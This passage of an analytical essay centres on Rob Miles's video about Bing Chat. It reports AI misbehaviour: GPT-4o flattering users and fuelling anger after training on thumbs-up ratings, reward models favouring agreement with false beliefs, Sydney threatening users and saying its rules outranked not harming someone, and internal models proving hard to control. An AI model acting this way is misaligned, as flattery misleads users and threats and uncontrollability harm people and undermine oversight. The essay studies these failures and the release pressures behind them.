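OpenAI had a similar problem in 2025. On 24 April it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's hidden instructions as a quick remedy. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

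OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

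OpenAI also relied heavily on users' approval in its tests before release. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. Microsoft had similarly pointed to users' approval of Bing Chat's answers in its first week, when the chatbot was also threatening people. Average approval across many users did not reveal a serious fault in either product, though only OpenAI had also trained its model on that approval.

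This is much better evidence than Sydney about the limits of RLHF, because OpenAI confirmed the training and described what it had changed. It does not show that human feedback always produces flattery. OpenAI said another part of the reward had been preventing flattery, and the company could not say exactly how much the thumbs ratings had contributed.

### A measurement of the same effect

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models give flattering answers higher scores. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The share was slightly higher when the user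 instead challenged a first answer by asking whether the model was sure.

They then tested whether the scores predicted behaviour. They had a model write several answers to each question and selected the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made the selected one more likely to repeat the user's mistake when the reward model favoured agreement, and more accurate when it favoured correction. A model trained with RLHF also agreed with mistakes more often than a matching model with only supervised fine-tuning.

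The formula for the ideal solution explains why the same method can make a model either more or less likely to agree with a false claim. Suppose the starting model agrees half the time and agreement scores one point more than correction. With β at 1, training raises the rate of agreement from 50 to 73 per cent. If correction scores one point more, the rate falls to 27 per cent. If the model starts out agreeing 1 per cent of the time, a one-point advantage for agreement raises the rate to less than 3 per cent, so a model that rarely agrees with false claims before training has some protection.

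Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the answer, since that person may believe the false claim in the message. They did not test this, but it fits the GPT-4o update, where the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from users. They also worked out the smallest penalty that would stop training from making a model more likely to agree with false claims. Developers would need a reliable way to detect such agreement before they could use the penalty, and Shapira and colleagues have not yet tried it in training.

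Sydney did almost the reverse of this in the *Avatar* argument. A model with a strong habit of agreeing would have accepted the user's correct date at once, but it would have accepted a wrong date just as readily. RLHF that rewarded agreement could have ended the argument without making the chatbot any better at judging who was right.

### How the 2026 safety report classifies Sydney

Bengio and colleagues cite the threats that Seth Lazar recorded as an example of misalignment, referring to Bing only as an early version of a leading chatbot. They call the chatbot misaligned because it produced outputs that nobody intended, which would be true whether the cause was missing RLHF, bad sample dialogues or the size of the model. They say it is unclear whether such cases foreshadow more harmful behaviour that could contribute to people losing control of AI systems.

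The cause matters more to their forecast than to their label. If Sydney lacked effective RLHF, companies could prevent much of this behaviour by doing the training properly, as OpenAI seems to have done with the released GPT-4. But Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find unwanted behaviour that the feedback rewards by mistake. More RLHF would not solve that problem unless the feedback improved.

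## The hurried release and how the video was received

Microsoft chose to release Sydney despite any gaps in its training, and Miles blamed competition. According to the summary of the Computerphile video, he argued that companies feel pressure to be first and neglect testing and alignment work, so the market can reward recklessness. He expected this to matter more as AI approached human-level general ability, and he thought people needed better safety norms because competition alone would not produce them.

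### Why each company has a reason to hurry

In a made-up example, two companies are building rival chatbots for a market worth 8 units of profit. Each can release its chatbot now or spend six more months making it safer. If both release at the same time, they get 4 each. If only one releases now, it gets 7 and the other gets 1. Releasing now also costs a company 2 in repairs and bad publicity.

| Illustration | B takes six more months | B releases now |
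|---|---|---|
| A takes six more months | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 5 |
| A releases now | A gets 5, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Company A does better by releasing now whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if B waits, and 2 instead of 1 if B also releases now. The same is true for B, so both release now and get 2 each, although they would have had 4 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

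In this example, hurrying gains a company 3 units before costs, so the company is better off hurrying as long as its costs from doing so are below 3. A fine of 2 for a hurried release would raise those costs from 2 to 4, making waiting the better choice whatever the other company did. New norms could have the same effect if customers or investors punished companies that broke them. The table also leaves out harm to users, which costs the company nothing unless someone makes the company pay for it.

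### Pressure from Google and from a partner

Google, the rival Miles had in mind, announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before Microsoft's launch. According to Branwen, the release had a hard deadline, and Nadella spoke of a race that Microsoft could win by cutting into Google's large profits from search advertising. Thurrott's *Report Details Internal Conflicts Over Microsoft's AI Push* (2023) also suggested that Microsoft had rushed the chatbot out to get more people using its ad-supported search engine.

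The evidence of pressure from OpenAI, Microsoft's own partner, is more detailed. In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the relationship, described tension between the two companies. OpenAI had given Microsoft only a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT's public release, while Microsoft was still building OpenAI's technology into Bing. An Ars Technica article, republished by Hong Kong's computer security centre, HKCERT, says some Microsoft executives had misgivings about the timing. Some employees worried that ChatGPT would steal Bing's "thunder", while others thought Microsoft could learn from how the public used it.

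The real situation was more complicated than the table shows. Microsoft was trying to get ahead of Google in search, but in chatbots it was already behind OpenAI, a company it had invested in and depended on.

### OpenAI's warning

The Journal also reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move more slowly. Early in 2023, OpenAI's staff warned about releasing a chatbot based on an unfinished GPT-4 without training it further, and said it would take time to reduce wrong or strange answers. Roach pointed out in *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* (2023) that Microsoft's later limit on chat length suggests the warning was sound.

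Miles had recorded the video three months before this report came out, so the report is good support for his guess that the release was rushed. Someone who knew the model well had asked for more time, and Microsoft went ahead. But the launch was on 7 February, so a warning given early in the year came at most a few weeks before it, and Microsoft would probably have had to postpone the launch to act on it.

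OpenAI's advice to release Bing's chatbot more slowly served its business interests as well as safety. ChatGPT competed with Bing, and OpenAI's and Microsoft's sales teams sometimes approached the same customers. OpenAI had also just released ChatGPT at short notice. The Journal's sources were anonymous, and some may have wanted to shift blame, but none of this makes the warning wrong.

### The GPT-4 test in India

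Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve releases. A working board could have protected both companies from the pressure to hurry. In 2025, the Journal reporter Keach Hagey published an account of Sam Altman's brief removal as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023. According to Windows Central's summary, Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. One of OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test from an employee, after an OpenAI board meeting that Altman had attended.

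*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* (2025), which summarizes an excerpt from Hagey's book, says that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the missing approval. He also told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" changes to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later discovered that it had approved only one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, called Hagey's article by far the best-researched account of the dismissal, though he was not a neutral judge, since he thought it largely confirmed his own earlier account.

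The India test shows that a safety check existed and that Microsoft bypassed it. It is weaker evidence that competition was the reason, because Microsoft could also have missed the approval through carelessness or poor communication. If the test began before ChatGPT came out, ChatGPT's popularity cannot explain the missed approval. The directors' ignorance still matters to Miles's argument, because they could not slow down a release they had not heard about.

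### Microsoft's defence

Mikhail Parakhin said Sydney's hostility had been "a genuine surprise". A year of trials, mostly in India and Indonesia, had drawn no such complaints, he said, and his team had been concentrating on accuracy, security and what Microsoft calls responsible AI. He added that when the team used the model to test itself, it was less inventive than real users and "very nice by default".

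A complaint that a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022 contradicts this. Even a real lack of complaints would have been weak evidence. If one conversation in 1,000 went badly and one affected user in 100 reported it, Microsoft would get about one complaint per 100,000 conversations. The first version of Sydney also used an older model, so part of that year's experience was with a different system from the one Microsoft launched in February.

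Nadella made a more general argument in a Wired interview published the same day as the Journal's article. He said that after he saw Sydney with GPT-4, Microsoft had to build a "safety harness" before launching it. But he thought the company could not do all of the alignment in a laboratory. To align a model with the world, he said, "you have to align it in the world and not in some simulation". A Microsoft spokesperson told Ars Technica that the company wanted to release AI tools with safeguards, learn from feedback and improve them quickly. The spokesperson also said that half of ordinary web searches go unanswered, a reason for the launch unrelated to rivals.

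Nadella was right that some problems appear only in public. Before the launch there were no news stories about Sydney for Bing to find, so Microsoft could not have seen the model respond to its own bad press. Thousands of users will also try things a test team does not think of. When they did, Microsoft reacted quickly and set the five-turn limit ten days after the launch.

His argument is less convincing as a defence of how Microsoft ran the release. The company could have set the limit on the first day and raised it gradually, which would still have let it learn from real users. It could also have tested long conversations before the launch, since that requires patience more than a large number of users. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about bizarre answers, though nobody had predicted that the chatbot would declare its love to a journalist.

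Miles's argument also has a gap. Competition explains why Microsoft was in a hurry, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT behaved much better, even though OpenAI was in the same race and had also moved quickly. Differences in training and experience probably account for much of that. The Journal reported that most Microsoft teams had no access to the inner workings of OpenAI's models, which would have made faults harder to understand and fix.

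The chatbot looked unfinished, as if it had learned only part of what an assistant needs to learn. 80,000 Hours' *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk* (2023) noted that it was often polite, often refused racist conversations and ended even its most threatening messages with smiling emojis. Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, thought the behaviour might be simple to fix and saw no risk of global catastrophe from Bing Chat itself. He was more worried that it illustrated companies racing to build ever larger "digital brains".

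### What Microsoft gained by hurrying

The early release did not let Bing overtake ChatGPT. Bing reached 100 million daily users in March 2023, but by June ChatGPT had nearly twice as many daily search sessions, according to figures from the analytics company YipitData cited by the Journal. In the Journal's view, Bing had not come close to ChatGPT's success.

The release does not seem to have hurt Microsoft much either. The company had some weeks of bad publicity and annoyed users with the turn limit, but it kept the product running and gradually allowed longer chats again. By June, Roach thought the chatbot was much improved. For Miles's argument, the limited harm to Microsoft is more worrying than the small gain. A company deciding whether to hurry has to guess what it might gain, and Microsoft's experience suggested that even a very public failure would do it little lasting damage.

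### The argument in 2026

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which THE Journal, an education technology magazine, described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft puts human control ahead of a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down, and must let a task fail rather than get around the rules to finish it. Sydney, by contrast, had told von Hagen that its rules were more important than not harming him.

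Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code describes how a model should behave, while Miles's argument is about when a company should release one. A company could adopt good rules and still release a model that didn't yet reliably follow them. Publishing the rules may help a little, because critics can hold the company to them.

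Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) is more directly relevant to the race. It reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved hard to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

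If the companies do hold these models back, they will have resisted the pressure that Microsoft gave in to in 2023. That would count against the simplest version of Miles's argument, in which every company releases as soon as it can. But employees were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only, an option the two-company table leaves out. A company could use a model to speed up its own work without selling it, and its rivals would still feel pressure to keep up. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

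### Who watched, and what it changed

There is little evidence about the effect of *Bing Chat Behaving Badly*. The clearest sign that people still used the video later is the Lethal Intelligence post, which reused a clip of Miles talking about arms races, probably from this video, and said that by 2025 his worst fears seemed to have come true. Lethal Intelligence makes material about the dangers of AI, so the post shows that campaigners still found the argument useful, but not that it had persuaded other viewers.

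There is more evidence about Miles's work as a whole. In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to compare channels by how much useful viewing they produced per dollar. He worked with Austin Chen of Manifund, which funds AI safety videos among other projects. For each channel, Abramovitch multiplied views by video length and by the share of each video that people watched, which he assumed was a third if the creator had not supplied data. He then applied three weights and divided by the cost.

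The first weight reflected the audience, with 1 representing an average person anywhere in the world. The second reflected how well a video conveyed an important message, compared with the average Miles video. The third, from −1 to 1, reflected how closely the message matched the evaluator's own values. Miles received an audience weight of 12 and the animated channel Rational Animations received 4, a difference that by itself tripled his score relative to theirs.

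Abramovitch based the high weight on an informal poll. He asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and all of them named Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Abramovitch acknowledged that the poll was biased, because he had met most of these people at two gatherings popular with San Francisco's AI safety community. Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos himself, pointed out that Miles was also the earliest YouTuber in the field and one of the few who appear on camera, which would make his name easy to remember.

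Miles disputed the figures when the study appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*. Abramovitch had assumed a cost of $100,000 a year for ten years, while Miles put his total funding at about $300,000. Chen replied that Abramovitch's figure was probably meant to include the income Miles had given up. Miles also said that the study seemed to leave out his Computerphile videos. Using a modified version of Abramovitch's program, he estimated that people had watched 97 million minutes of the ones about AI, about twice the 46 million recorded for his own channel.

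The next table shows how much these choices change the result before any weights.

| What counts | Viewing time | Cost | Minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles's channel, Abramovitch's estimate | 31.6 million minutes | $1 million | 32 |
| Miles's channel, his own data | 46.4 million minutes | $1 million | 46 |
| His channel and Computerphile | 143.7 million minutes | $1 million | 144 |
| His channel and Computerphile, his funding figure | 143.7 million minutes | $300,000 | 479 |

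The last two rows probably make him look better than they should, because Computerphile presumably paid some of the costs of its own videos. The estimate for Computerphile also assumes that viewers watched a third of each video, and it covers years of conversations, not just the one about Bing Chat. Still, it suggests that Miles reached more people through Computerphile than through his own channel. Abramovitch described Computerphile's audience as largely young people interested in science and technology, a group he particularly wanted to reach.

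Other critics objected to counting minutes at all. Michael Dickens argued that the hundredth minute someone watches probably matters much less than the first. When he ranked ten channels by views per dollar instead, Miles came seventh. Another commenter said that counting minutes watched is like judging a charity by how many bed nets it hands out rather than by how many cases of malaria it prevents.

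In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), Trazzi proposed counting what viewers do after watching. His best example was a Siliconversations video that urged viewers to email their political representatives about AI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. A Rational Animations video with 1.4 million views seems to have produced far fewer. Trazzi had a stake in the argument, since the study had given his own channels very low weights. He conceded that counting actions could be short-sighted, because a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years.

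That difficulty applies especially to the Bing Chat video, which mainly explains a subject. A better test would be to ask viewers about their beliefs before and after watching. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about such risks, has used surveys to measure the effect of articles and some videos. It found that, on average, 22 per cent of people had a lasting change of mind about whether AI threatens human existence. Neither that figure nor the popularity of Miles's other videos shows whether this video changed its viewers' beliefs.
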